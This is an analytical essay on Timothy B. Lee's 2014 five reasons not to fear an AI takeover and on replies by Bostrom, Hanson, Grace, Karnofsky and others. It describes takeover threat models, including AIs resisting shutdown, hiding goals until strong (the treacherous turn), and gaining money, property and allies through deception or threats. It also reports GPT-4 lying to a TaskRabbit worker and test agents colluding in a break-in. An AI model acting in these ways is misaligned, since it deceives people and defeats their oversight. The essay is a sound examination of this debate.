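# Timothy B. Lee's five reasons not to worry about superintelligence

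## The article, its date and what it answered

In August 2014 the American journalist Timothy B. Lee published a short article on the news site Vox giving five reasons why superintelligent computers would not take over the world. In this debate, a superintelligence is a machine mind far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field of thought. A takeover means one or more AIs gaining control of the world against humanity's will. Lee was replying to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considered a takeover a serious possibility. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* had come out in Britain that July.

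Lee wrote about technology for Vox and had studied computer science at the University of Minnesota. In *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, a November 2023 post in Understanding AI, the newsletter he now runs, he recalls a class project from December 2001. He and two teammates wrote a chess program that listed every possible sequence of four moves, scored the resulting positions by counting pieces, and worked backwards to the best move. It checkmated the professor in front of the class. Lee thinks chess has since misled many people about AI, because its rules are simple and the players can see everything, which isn't true of most of life.

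### What Bostrom argued

Vox published Dylan Matthews's interview with Bostrom, *Oxford professor thinks artificial intelligence will destroy us all* (2014), three days before Lee's answer to Bostrom's argument. Matthews summarized the argument in three steps: machines come to exceed human intelligence, use that intelligence to improve themselves, and end up pursuing goals that conflict with ours.

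Bostrom was cautious about when machines might reach human-level intelligence. In *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, a September 2014 interview from Oxford University Press, he mentioned a survey of AI experts whose median answer gave even odds of this happening by the middle of the century, and added that it could come much sooner or much later. He was bolder about how far machines could go after that. *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Miles Brundage's 2015 review of the book, lists the advantages Bostrom saw in a digital mind: people can copy it, edit it, and give it more memory and processing power. In Bostrom's view, the distance from a village idiot to Einstein is probably smaller than the distance from Einstein to a superintelligence. He also considered other routes to superintelligence, including genetic enhancement and sped-up software copies of human brains, but he thought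 AI was the most plausible one.

The second step is the intelligence explosion, a process in which an AI improves its own design, each improvement making the next one easier, so that its ability rises very fast. Bostrom treats the speed of improvement as a fraction. On top is "optimization power", the effort that goes into making the system smarter. Underneath is "recalcitrance", meaning how hard it is to make the system smarter. With I for intelligence, O for effort and R for difficulty:

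dI/dt = O / R

The effort O changes slowly while human engineers supply it. At what Bostrom calls the crossover point, the system starts to do most of the work of improving itself, and from then on O grows with the system's intelligence I. If O = cI for some constant c, and the difficulty R stays fixed, then dI/dt = (c/R)I, so intelligence grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If the difficulty also rises in proportion to intelligence, so that R = kI, then dI/dt = c/k, and intelligence grows linearly, without an explosion. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how quickly the problem gets harder, which nobody knew in 2014.

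Several people said so at the time, and Brundage cites three of them. The economist Robin Hanson, writing a month before Lee, argued that "intelligence" is only a name for being good at many mental tasks using many separate mental modules, so there is no one place to improve it and no plausible way for one project to get far ahead of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that more funding, a rough stand-in for effort, speeds up technical progress. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that machines might hit a wall of growing complexity, perhaps the same one that human intelligence faces. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate rise likely enough to take seriously, though he did not rule out a slow one. He thought that in a fast or moderate rise, a single project might get far enough ahead to achieve its goals on a global scale, whatever they were.

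The third step in Bostrom's argument is that the machine's goals would be bad. Newcomers misunderstand this step most often, because they assume he expected machines to be malicious. He based it on two claims. The "orthogonality thesis" holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a mind as sharp as Einstein's could care only about counting blades of grass. The "instrumental convergence thesis" holds that very different final goals lead to some of the same sub-goals, such as staying in existence, keeping one's goals intact, getting smarter and acquiring resources. An AI with almost any goal would therefore have some reason to stop people from switching it off.

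Bostrom's stock example is a machine whose goal is to get as many paper clips as possible. In Chen's (2014) retelling in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, the machine starts by collecting paper clips, sees that it could get more if it were smarter, improves itself, then buys and steals them and perhaps turns the whole earth into a factory. In the Oxford University Press interview, Bostrom added that the machine might also want the atoms in our bodies. Getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend is what researchers now call alignment. Bostrom thought nobody yet knew how to do this for a superintelligence. He also expected that a machine with no way to act on the physical world might manipulate people into acting for it.

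Some readers of the example thought that no superintelligent machine would have such a stupid goal. That reply conflicts with the orthogonality thesis. Defending the reply would require showing that intelligence tends to bring good goals with it, which Lee did not try to do.

### The date

Lee's article dates from August 2014, although people usually date it to 2015 and give it the headline *Will artificial intelligence destroy humanity? Here are 5 reasons not to worry*. Its web address contains the date 22 August 2014, followed by the words "5 reasons we shouldnt worry about super intelligent computers taking", presumably the beginning of the original headline. The Matthews interview is dated 19 August 2014, and Czapala (2014), a member of an electronics forum, had started a thread about the interview by that morning. On 28 August the engineering trade magazine Electronic Design summarised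 all five of Lee's reasons in *Robots will not achieve world domination* (2014), which describes his article as partly a response to Bostrom's comments in the earlier Vox piece. This account of the five reasons relies on that summary and its quotations, not on the Vox page.

So Lee was responding, at least in part, to an interview, and he wrote before Bostrom's book reached American shops, which according to Chen happened in September. That may be why he addresses the general idea of a machine takeover and mostly doesn't discuss the details of Bostrom's case.

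It is unclear when Vox changed the headline, or whether it added references to Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking at the same time. Neither name appears in Electronic Design's summary. But Musk's views on AI were already news by then. Brundage cites a Gigaom article on what Musk had got right and wrong, and its web address contains the date 4 August 2014. Hawking's warning seems to have drawn wide attention later. In December, the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) described comments by both men as recent, and the following March Fortune's *Forget the naysayers robots pose no threat to humanity these experts say* (2015) quoted Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates together as the worried camp. This is guesswork, but Musk could have been in Lee's article from the start, while Hawking looks more like an addition.

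Lee's own memory fits the later date. In his 2023 post he says he did not find Bostrom convincing "back in 2015", though he had already expressed his doubts in print in the summer of 2014.

### The five reasons and the gap in them

Stripped of their arguments, the reasons are these:

1. Genuine intelligence needs practical experience, because most of what it takes to solve hard problems is not in any book.
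2. Machines depend on people for energy, materials and repairs, and are likely to go on doing so.
3. Brains are too hard to copy in software, because small errors in modelling each neuron add up to large errors in the whole.
4. Power comes from relationships with other people more than from intelligence.
5. Intelligence will lose value as it becomes abundant, and naturally scarce things such as land, energy and minerals will be worth the most.

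Lee's points about experience and brains cast doubt on whether a superintelligence will arrive, or at least on whether it will arrive by the routes people expected. His points about dependence and relationships concern what a very intelligent machine could accomplish, so they would hold even if one did arrive. His point about abundance is economic and concerns how much intelligence would be worth if it were plentiful.

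Lee doesn't answer Bostrom's third step, since none of his five reasons is that an AI's goals would be good. The little he says that bears on it suggests that he had a different danger in mind. He writes that a computer would be no better than a human scientist at recruiting people for "an evil plot", and he opens with the *Terminator* and *Matrix* films. Matthews had invited this by sending his own readers to *Terminator*. When the Oxford University Press interviewer asked Bostrom about the same film, he said that the scenarios that make good stories are probably not the likely ones. He thought it far more probable that nothing unusual would happen until suddenly everyone was dead.

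Lee could still be right despite the gap, because a machine's goals matter much less if it cannot become superintelligent or cannot get anything done without willing human help. But the list offers no other reassurance to someone who doubts its claims about capability and power.

Lee has mostly kept to this strategy. In Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a 2025 review of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he splits their case into the claims that people are on the way to building superhuman AI, that such systems will gain a lot of power over the physical world, and that nobody knows how to make sure they use it well. He disputes the second claim. On goals he concedes a surprising amount, agreeing that people won't be able to design AI models that predictably follow human instructions or values. He also expects that people will still be able to copy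 a leading model and give the copies different goals, which is a little hard to reconcile with that concession. A year earlier, in the comments on a post at Understanding AI, a reader had told him that he needed an argument against instrumental convergence in systems with wide powers to act. Lee's answer was again about power. He did not expect AI systems to have such powers, because people would want to keep them on a fairly tight leash. The closest he seems to come to an argument about goals is another reply in the same thread, apparently his, which says that greed and ambition are human traits that smarter machines need not have. Bostrom could agree with that, because his paper-clip machine has no greed or ambition in the human sense and takes the world apart because the atoms are useful.

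### Who answered it

Hardly anyone replied to Lee's article by name. Luke Muehlhauser (2015) kept a running list of such exchanges, *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks*. He was well placed to know of any reply, as a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the problem. On 20 August 2015 a reader linked to Lee's article and asked whether anyone had responded to it. "Not that I know of," Muehlhauser answered three days later. The article did not qualify for the list anyway, because the list covers only critics who published after the book's release on 3 September 2014, and Lee's article appeared twelve days before that. No later reply to the Vox article by name has come to light, though one may exist in an old forum thread.

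The article's absence from Muehlhauser's list is little evidence of how good the five reasons are. The list consists largely of replies to AI researchers and well-known academics, such as Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun and Steven Pinker, and a short piece by a journalist was easy to pass over. The entries also give a fair idea of what people worried about superintelligence thought their critics were getting wrong. Six of the twenty are labelled "malevolence confusion", meaning the mistake of supposing that the fear is about evil machines. Lee's "evil plot" might well have received the same label.

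Brundage complained more broadly that many op-eds of those months tried to debunk Musk and Gates by pointing to the limits of present-day AI. In his view, they therefore missed a key point of the book, which is that keeping a highly intelligent system safe may be hard enough to deserve serious research now, even if such systems are decades away. He was writing about other articles, and his criticism applies only partly to Lee's. It applies to Lee's argument that today's robots have nothing like the self-replicating cell and are unlikely to get it soon, but not to his claim that power comes from relationships, which, if true, would still be true decades from now.

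People began answering Lee directly once he had a newsletter with a comments section. The most thorough reply is a very long comment under his 2023 post at Understanding AI. One of its objections also applies to the Vox article: the reader disputes the step from "this seems unlikely" to "this is not a problem". A 1% chance of everyone dying means about 80 million expected deaths. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory tracks asteroids with as little as a 0.00001% chance of hitting the earth, and few people would dismiss one with a 1% chance.

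This seems right as an objection to a headline about not worrying. Lee's five reasons for thinking a takeover improbable justify ignoring it only if they make it very improbable. But the comparison is weak in one respect, because astronomers calculate the odds of an impact from measured orbits, whereas the reader picked the 1% for AI to make the point. How low the estimate should be depends on how good Lee's arguments are.

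### Lee's later writing on the question

Lee has come back to the subject repeatedly at Understanding AI:

- **November 2023:** in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, he allows that AI may eventually surpass people at almost all cognitive tasks, but denies that a single system could take over.
- **August 2024:** Understanding AI's *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots* turns the complaint about films against the people who are worried.
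- **26 August 2024:** Lee (2024), in *What the AI safety movement can learn from the self-driving industry*, asks for a more specific debate about safety.
- **2025:** *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* is his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
- **2026:** no new post by Lee on the question has turned up.

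## Can a machine become superintelligent without experience or a copied brain?

Lee's first reason concerns how anyone acquires knowledge. As Electronic Design retells it, he imagines a brilliant English speaker locked in a room with stacks of books about the Chinese language. Lee thinks this person would never become fluent without talking to Chinese speakers, who supply the shades of meaning and the social conventions. His question is whether anyone could learn to give the right answers in Chinese from books, whereas the philosopher John Searle had earlier used his own, famous Chinese room to ask whether something that gives the right answers thereby understands Chinese.

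Lee used the room to support the much broader claim that most of the information people need for solving hard problems isn't written down, so reasoning alone won't get them to the answers. This implies both that nobody can become competent from text and that text leaves out facts, so even a mind that had absorbed every book would have to go and find things out. He was mostly wrong about learning from text, but his case about missing facts is much better.

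### Learning from text

A large language model is an AI system trained to predict what comes next in very large amounts of text, and then trained further to be useful. The leading models write fluent Chinese, which they learned mainly from text.

A commenter at the blog Astral Codex Ten used almost the same example as Lee, an American locked in a padded cell with nothing but Chinese books and websites, but drew the opposite conclusion. The commenter was alarmed that GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, could often pass for human in conversation despite having no senses at all, when no human could learn to do anything similar. So Lee may well have been right about the person in the room, but his point didn't carry over to machines. This is partly because a model trains on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. That text also includes a vast number of online conversations between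 Chinese speakers, which contain many of the social conventions Lee had in mind.

A defender of Lee could say that language models don't learn from text alone. After the text-prediction stage, companies ask people to compare the model's answers, train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and then adjust the language model to score well with it. This gives the model some contact with speakers, but it mostly teaches the model to follow instructions and behave acceptably, using language it already has. The GPT-3 in the comment was a base model, which hadn't been through this stage. Companies also let models attempt huge numbers of problems with checkable answers and reinforce whatever worked. This is practice, so Lee has a point about the value of experience, but a model can get this experience inside a computer.

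Mathematics is the hardest test so far of what a machine can do this way. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AIs, or people with heavy help from AI, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic used the company's internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers.

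*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the month before, OpenAI had given a model about 4,000 major open problems and published results on 372 of them. Of these, 63% are full solutions and 27% settle special cases. For 42% there is a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Only 78 are counterexamples, so the model wasn't mainly finding the odd case that breaks a rule. The average result took about three hours of ordinary computing.

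This poses a problem for a claim Lee made in the comments under his 2023 post at Understanding AI. A reader had asked whether models could learn from text that other models write. Lee replied that in most domains such text can only summarize what is already in the training data, and that new knowledge comes only from interactions with the external world. The phrase "most domains" allows for exceptions, and mathematics is evidently one.

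But missing facts matter least in mathematics, because the definitions are all written down and mathematicians can check a proof without doing experiments. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical implications of the October results, although he has no doubt that some of the ideas will be useful once mathematicians understand them. The results show that reasoning alone can solve hard problems, but they are much weaker evidence that it can develop drugs or rockets.

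Even optimists about AI accept a further limit. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030 but still says that models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive at work. Lee had made the related point in his comments that the information an organization runs on is scattered through it in little pieces, and that some of it is tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and can't put into words. A model that learned on the job as well as a new employee does could pick up much of this, so the limit seems to apply to present models more than to machines in general.

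### Facts that nobody has written down

People can worry about superintelligence and still accept that it would need to learn from the world. Muehlhauser commented on a popular account in which a machine goes from human level to 170,000 times more intelligent in 90 minutes. He wrote that lots of knowledge comes from interacting with the world, and that faster computing can't supply all of it. The disagreement is over how much interaction a machine would need and how slow that interaction would be.

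In the comments under the 2023 post at Understanding AI, one reader argued that an AI no cleverer than a person would still look like a genius, because it could work hundreds of times faster and never tire. Lee agreed that a million AIs thinking at 100 times human speed could design a rocket much sooner than a human team. But he said somebody would still have to build and test the rocket, and he saw limited room for AI to speed that up.

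A reader answered that physical tests are only a shortcut for people who can't simulate everything. Lee replied that nobody will ever simulate a launch atom by atom, so every simulation leaves things out, and the only way to learn whether it left out something important is to launch a rocket and compare. A supplier might also send a part that doesn't match its specification, which would make the real rocket different from the simulated one.

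The reader then pointed out that engineers use what they learned from earlier skyscrapers to get new designs right the first time, without building prototypes and watching them collapse. If more data can reduce the number of tests to one, the reader asked, why not to zero? Skyscrapers are a favourable example for this argument, because a new tower uses familiar materials under familiar loads. Past data would help less with a machine unlike anything people have built. But the reader also argued, without relying on skyscrapers, that a hostile superintelligence could still run tests, many of them at once, as long as it needed few enough and finished them quickly enough to stay ahead of people. That seems right, and it turns Lee's objection into one about speed.

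Jack Clark, who writes a newsletter on AI research, describes a benchmark that tests this skill on a small scale in AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction. The agent gets a sample of an unknown material, one heating experiment, and a simulator of how heat moves through the sample, and it can design up to four more experiments. It has to work out the material's thermal properties and give error ranges. The simulator may have the physics wrong, and nobody tells the agent. The task reflects both Lee's worry about simplifying assumptions and his reader's hope of learning a lot from a few tests.

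Drug development shows how slow real-world tests can be. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, but then had to test it on patients like any other drug. Better models can shorten the search for a molecule, but doctors still have to wait to see what happens in patients' lungs. The comparison with a takeover is loose, though, because much of a drug trial goes into showing that the treatment is safe, and a machine trying to harm people could skip that part.

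Lee makes the most general version of his argument in his 2025 Understanding AI review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and he draws on the book itself to make it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers failed to craft an AI but succeeded in growing one. A procedure called gradient descent gradually adjusts the numbers inside a model until it performs well, and nobody has to understand what forms inside it. They compare this to evolution, which gave peacocks long tails that make it harder to escape predators, and which could easily have produced something else. They conclude that some systems are too complex for anyone, however clever, to predict in detail.

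Lee likes the idea that some systems are beyond prediction, and thinks it undermines the book's guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA", after which it could design its own life forms. He argues that living organisms must be among the unpredictable systems, so a superintelligence would have to experiment on them, and experiments are slow and often go wrong. He expects the same of wars and elections.

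He has found a real tension in the book, but given the history of AI, I don't think it settles the matter.

 

Engineers built powerful language models without ever understanding how they worked inside, by trying things and keeping what worked. An AI could approach biology the same way, but it would need a great many trials. This supports Lee's point, because a computer can make a training adjustment in seconds, while a cell culture takes days to grow.

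In *Rethinking AI*, Sarah Constantin ends up close to this position, though she has changed her mind about much else. Her April 2023 essay "Why I Am Not An AI Doomer" rested mostly on doubt that machine learning would ever acquire whatever makes human intelligence special. She no longer has that doubt and expects the industry to build full minds eventually. She had also assumed that nobody would invest heavily in robots that learn, but then the robotics company Figure AI raised $675 million. She concludes that difficulty and expense don't permanently block something lucrative enough. But she still holds that mastery of the physical world has to come from interacting with it, and she is willing to bet that no drug will enter clinical trials without laboratory experiments before the animal tests. These views are compatible because, if companies do build capable robots, machines will be able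 to run experiments themselves, and the need for experience will slow them down but not stop them.

### The dispute with Hanson about copying brains

Lee's third reason is about whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain and running a copy of it as software. His argument that small errors add up goes back to at least 2011, when he criticized an interview in which Robin Hanson said that people could "port" a brain to a computer without understanding how the brain works.

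*Signal Mappers Decouple*, Hanson's reply on Overcoming Bias, quotes Lee's argument at length. Lee says one computer can emulate another perfectly because people designed both. Their specifications list which details matter, so a programmer can reproduce those and ignore the physics of the chip. The brain evolved and has no specification, so anyone who models it has to guess which details matter, and Lee argues that the guess will always leave out something that affects the result.

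Hanson answered that the brain has a function, which is to process signals. A signal processor works only if its signals are well shielded from everything else going on in the material, so the features that matter should be a tiny fraction of the physical detail. Weather has neither this function nor this shielding. Copying a signal processor only requires finding out how each part turns inputs into outputs and building something that does the same. As evidence, Hanson pointed to the 200,000 people who then had artificial ears, and to brains' ability to keep working after a knock on the head or a moderate dose of drugs that interfere with the chemicals neurons use to signal. He predicted that emulations would replace workers in most of the economy, and he thought emulations equivalent to people on mild drugs would be good enough for that, so they could be less accurate than Lee supposed.

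In *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, Lee thought the ears were a poor example. Engineers had known for more than a century how to turn sound into electrical signals, and they built the artificial ear to their own design, without scanning a natural one. Nobody has a comparable description of what the brain does. Lee also thought Hanson had changed his position, since finding the brain's key signals requires understanding it in some detail after all. Hanson replied that decent models of each type of cell would be enough, and that some already existed.

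Readers at Overcoming Bias also objected. A neurophysiologist who had studied individual neurons for 15 years called the idea of modelling the whole brain soon "completely and totally absurd", because people knew so little about its wiring and cell types. Another reader said that artificial ears work because the brain adapts to them, not because they are accurate. But this supports Hanson's argument, since a brain that can learn to use a poor signal also tolerates a fair amount of error.

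Later research undercut one of Lee's examples. He wrote that even the most powerful computers were unlikely to predict the folded shape of an arbitrary protein "within our lifetimes", because the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method for solving it stays fast as the problem gets bigger. A commenter quickly pointed out that NP-hardness describes the worst cases, and that typical ones may be much easier. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted most of the proteins in a blind test with an accuracy close to that of laboratory measurement. It learned from the many structures that experimenters had worked out over decades, rather than simulating the physics of folding. So Lee underestimated how well a machine could predict a complicated natural system, although AlphaFold needed a great deal of experimental data to do it.

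### How exact a copy would have to be

A simple calculation illustrates Lee's comparison with weather forecasting. Suppose a model starts with an error of one part in a million, and the error doubles at every step. After n steps the error is 2ⁿ / 1,000,000, so it reaches full size at about n = 20. Making the starting measurement a thousand times more accurate adds only about ten steps. This is why forecasters can't say where each raindrop will fall next month, and if brains behave the same way, nobody could use a copy to predict what the original will be thinking a year from now.

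But an emulation doesn't have to predict that. Joshua Grass, a commenter under Lee's reply, proposed keeping a brain in a jar, running a scanned copy with the same inputs, and comparing the two after a year. The copy has predicted the brain if they match, and has simulated it if they differ but both still function. Grass added that someone who wakes up five minutes late might also be a different person a year later, and nobody would call that a malfunction. Lee told another commenter that he had focused on prediction because Hanson had done so in the interview. But for the question of superintelligence, it only matters whether the copy functions.

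One version of Lee's argument survives this. An error in the starting state sends a good model down a different path, but an error in the model of the neuron itself might produce a brain that doesn't work at all. People have to build models to find out whether it would, and they have started with models of flies.

Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled the whole brain of an adult fruit fly from its connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. The model has more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million connections. Every neuron follows the same simple rule, adding up incoming signals and firing when the total passes a threshold. When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly identified neurons that respond to taste and that flies need to start feeding. They tested other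 predictions by using light to switch on neurons in living flies. This gives Hanson some support, since a crude model of each cell was enough to make these predictions. But the study covered only feeding and grooming, which are much simpler than reasoning.

Work on copying larger brains is at an earlier stage. In April 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion connections, along with recordings from roughly 75,000 of the neurons. This is not yet a running copy of a mouse brain. Lee assumed that a human brain has 100 billion neurons, which is 800,000 times as many as the fly model has.

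### Why the difficulty of copying brains matters so little

Lee may therefore have been right that emulating a human brain is extremely hard, but that is almost no reassurance, because AI developers didn't need to emulate one. Bostrom had thought AI was a likelier route than emulation. Lee wrote in 2011 that if strong AI ever came, it would come from understanding at a high level how the brain works and then rebuilding that in conventional software. Developers didn't need that understanding either. They trained large networks on text and got systems that now prove theorems, though they still can't fully explain how those systems work.

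Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, observe that human-level AI seemed far-fetched a decade ago and that many of the largest AI organisations now aim to build it within the next decade. Lee also finds the prospect less remote than he once did. In his 2025 review at Understanding AI, he writes that sceptics who think superintelligence is too far away to worry about are "too complacent". He doesn't know when machines will surpass human intelligence, but he expects enough progress over the next decade that people should start taking the question seriously. His remaining disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is about how much power such a machine could get.

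## Would a superintelligent machine need people's help?

Lee also argued that even a very clever machine would have little power of its own. It would need people to keep it running and to carry out its plans.

### Who would repair the machines

In 2014 Lee conceded that robots might one day maintain computers and each other, but he thought it unlikely. In a passage Electronic Design quotes, he wrote that robots able to build, fix and supply all the world's machines would be "fantastically complex". They would need more robots to service them, and those robots would need servicing too, in an infinite regress. Evolution avoided this, he wrote, by starting with the cell, a fairly simple building block that copies itself.

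The regress stops once repair robots can repair each other. Suppose that looking after one machine, including making its spare parts, takes a fraction m of another machine's working time. Then 1,000 machines need 1,000m repairers, those repairers need another 1,000m², and so on. If m is below 1, the total number of machines is

1,000 × (1 + m + m² + …) = 1,000 / (1 − m)

If each machine takes up a tenth of one repairer's time (m = 0.1), about 111 repairers can maintain the first 1,000 machines and themselves. If m is 1 or more, the number of repairers needed grows without limit and Lee is right. His argument therefore depends on how much upkeep the machines need, and the regress alone can't show that they could never maintain themselves.

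Human economies already work this way. When doctors fall ill, other doctors treat them, and this doesn't require an endless series of doctors. Lee's own example, the cell, works this way too. It can maintain itself even though no molecule in it copies itself unaided. Ribosomes, which assemble proteins, make the proteins that go into new ribosomes, following instructions in DNA that other proteins copy.

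The calculation does depend on machines being able to do every job, which is a much harder condition to meet. Robots that could make everything except one essential bearing would still need people. Each machine that the Dutch company ASML makes for printing advanced chips has more than 100,000 parts, from thousands of suppliers, and a self-sufficient AI would need a replacement for that whole network.

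Robots can do some of this work. The Japanese company FANUC has used robots to assemble other robots since 2001, and its factory can run unsupervised for weeks. Figure AI, the company whose fundraising helped change Constantin's mind, reported in November 2025 that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina. The forearm failed most often, and the company's engineers redesigned it for the next model. The work was repetitive, people had arranged the building for it, and people did the repairs. Fixing a power line after a storm is much harder to automate, because every job is different.

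A reader of another post at Understanding AI expected robots to learn such jobs soon, and suggested banning robots with human-level dexterity so that computers would keep needing people. Someone else proposed a milder rule, that repair robots should take orders only from an operator on site. The first reader replied that inspectors could check a robot's dexterity much more easily than they could detect a hidden internet connection. Both readers treated machines' dependence on people, Lee's second reason, as something that would have to be preserved by law, whereas Lee predicted that machines were "likely to remain" dependent.

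Dependence also gives people less control than Lee's argument needs. Farmers have rarely held power, even though kings depended on them for food. A computer needs the staff of a power station, but they work for wages and don't have to approve of what it does. Until machines can replace those workers, an AI that wanted to survive would have good reason not to kill everyone, but it could still gain power over people or wait until it no longer needed them.

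### Intelligence and power

Lee's fourth reason is that relationships matter more than intelligence for getting power. He illustrated the point with a picture of the current and last four American presidents, and observed that scientists, philosophers and chess prodigies don't run societies. He wrote that any plausible takeover would need the cooperation of thousands of people, and that a computer would be no better than a human scientist at getting it.

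Lee's 2025 review at Understanding AI has better examples. Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard helped build the atomic bomb and Alan Turing helped break Nazi codes, but none of them ended up with much political power. Their ideas were useful only because governments could enrich uranium and intercept messages on a vast scale, so the work strengthened Roosevelt, Churchill and Truman. Lee adds that chess players start with equal forces, which lets a small difference in skill decide the game. A rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies, which wouldn't want to give theirs up.

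Some people who worry about AI accept much of this. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, observes that elephants don't rule gnats and that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force. People with an IQ of 130 earn only very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. Money, allies and a reputation for trustworthiness also bring power, and an AI might have none of them. Grace thinks human power comes mostly from sharing discoveries and adding to them over generations. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean.

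One reply is that all people are about equally clever compared with a superintelligence, so we can learn little from the differences among them. Grace answers that the best and worst human chess players are about 2,000 rating points apart, while amateur play and random moves are somewhere between 400 and 2,800 points apart, so the human range is not a tiny part of the scale. This is a fair answer, though it can't show what happens far above the human range. Grace also expects AIs to be better than people at absorbing what society knows and at coordinating with each other, and concludes that the danger is a reasonable concern, though not overwhelmingly likely.

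Bostrom would object to separating relationships from intelligence, since winning people over is itself a mental skill. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of a chapter of his book, lists six abilities that would help an AI take control: "social manipulation," self-improvement, strategy, hacking, inventing technology and making money. He counts an ability as a superpower only if it far exceeds what the rest of civilization can do together. An AI strong in one of these areas might use it to acquire the other abilities, so a machine that was good at AI research but bad with people could build its own social skills.

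Presidents are awkward examples for Lee because, although they may not be good at physics, most are unusually good at judging what people want to hear, and a machine could learn that too. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review the summary quotes, doubted the more basic assumption that much greater intelligence brings correspondingly greater power. He pointed out that our ancestors' brains grew a great deal before humans appeared, but this growth didn't give those ancestors any spectacular control over the world.

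Bostrom's second reply is that an AI could conceal bad goals. While it was weak, it would have reason to behave well, because people would switch it off if it didn't. It would cooperate more as it grew more capable, until it was strong enough to act openly. He called this the treacherous turn. If he is right, the AI doesn't need to recruit anyone to "an evil plot", because it can gain customers, money and trust by being useful. The weakness of this reply is that a safe AI could also behave well for years. People therefore couldn't tell from good behaviour whether an AI was safe, and would need some other way to find out what it was aiming at.

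### Hiring people over the internet

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski made an argument similar to Lee's, using the example of Stephen Hawking and his cat. Hawking was far cleverer than the cat, but that didn't make him good at predicting its behaviour or physically able to control it. Matthew Graves replied in 2017, in MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, that an internet connection is enough to get things done in a modern economy. Software can trade shares, rent computers and send emails, and an AI that needed a physical task done, such as putting a cat in a carrier, could hire somebody on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs. People are also easier to influence than cats, because someone can persuade, hire or blackmail them using only text.

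Something like this happened six years later. OpenAI reported that during a safety test, its GPT-4 model had asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots off websites. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. Researchers had set up the test and helped the model along, and the job was trivial. But the worker didn't need to trust or like the model to help it, and didn't know the request came from a machine.

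Cegłowski had also said that a single genius can't do much alone. MIRI replied that a server farm would be more like whole villages of Einsteins, in which any new skill spreads to everyone at once. Holden Karnofsky takes this idea furthest, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He assumes only an AI that can do whatever a person can do working remotely, not a superintelligent one. Developing such a system takes far more computing power than running it. Using another researcher's estimates and assuming the system arrives around 2036, he calculates that the computers used to develop it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That many copies would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population, and they could earn money to rent more computers.

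The copies would then need somewhere safe from people who wanted to turn them off. Cold Takes suggests they could use payment, deception or threats to get people to rent property for them, or promise to treat their allies well after taking over. They could also stay on a company's own servers while appearing to do their jobs. From there they could develop weapons and recruit more people.

Lee answered this essay in the comments at Understanding AI. He imagined an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers, and asked what it would do next. In most developed countries it would need a permit to build a large factory, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. The people it hired would realize they were building killer robots, and some would tell the government. If it built on a remote Pacific island instead, it would first need a port and an airport,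 and the American government would probably notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops could make plenty of guns, but not the heavy equipment needed to win a global war.

This is probably Lee's best argument, because it turns a vague phrase about overpowering civilization into a list of things somebody would have to do. It works well against an AI that starts outside society and has to build an army from nothing, but less well against Karnofsky's main scenario, in which companies and governments have already put AIs in charge of robots and weapons, legally and for their own reasons. Karnofsky also mentions biological weapons, which wouldn't require a large factory.

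The Manhattan Project, which Lee uses to show that scientists don't end up in power, also complicates his point about suspicious workers. It employed over a hundred thousand people, most of whom didn't know they were helping to build a bomb. Secrecy on that scale was possible partly because the project had the American government's authority, which a rogue AI would lack unless it could borrow or fake it.

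Another of his readers thought an AI could manage without conspirators. If it infected an Amazon warehouse, it could send goods anywhere, because the staff follow the system's packing instructions. If it controlled Google Maps, it could send drivers into traffic jams. Lee called these good examples but had trouble seeing how traffic jams and toy drones would let an AI take over the world.

Lee also argues that people would have AIs on their side. In his 2025 review at Understanding AI, he says the question is whether the best AI could become dramatically smarter than people advised by the second-best AI. Cold Takes anticipates this argument and replies that a balance of power helps only if the AIs don't join forces against people. Some of OpenAI's test agents did so on a small scale in a July 2026 break-in.

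### What experiments show about persuasion

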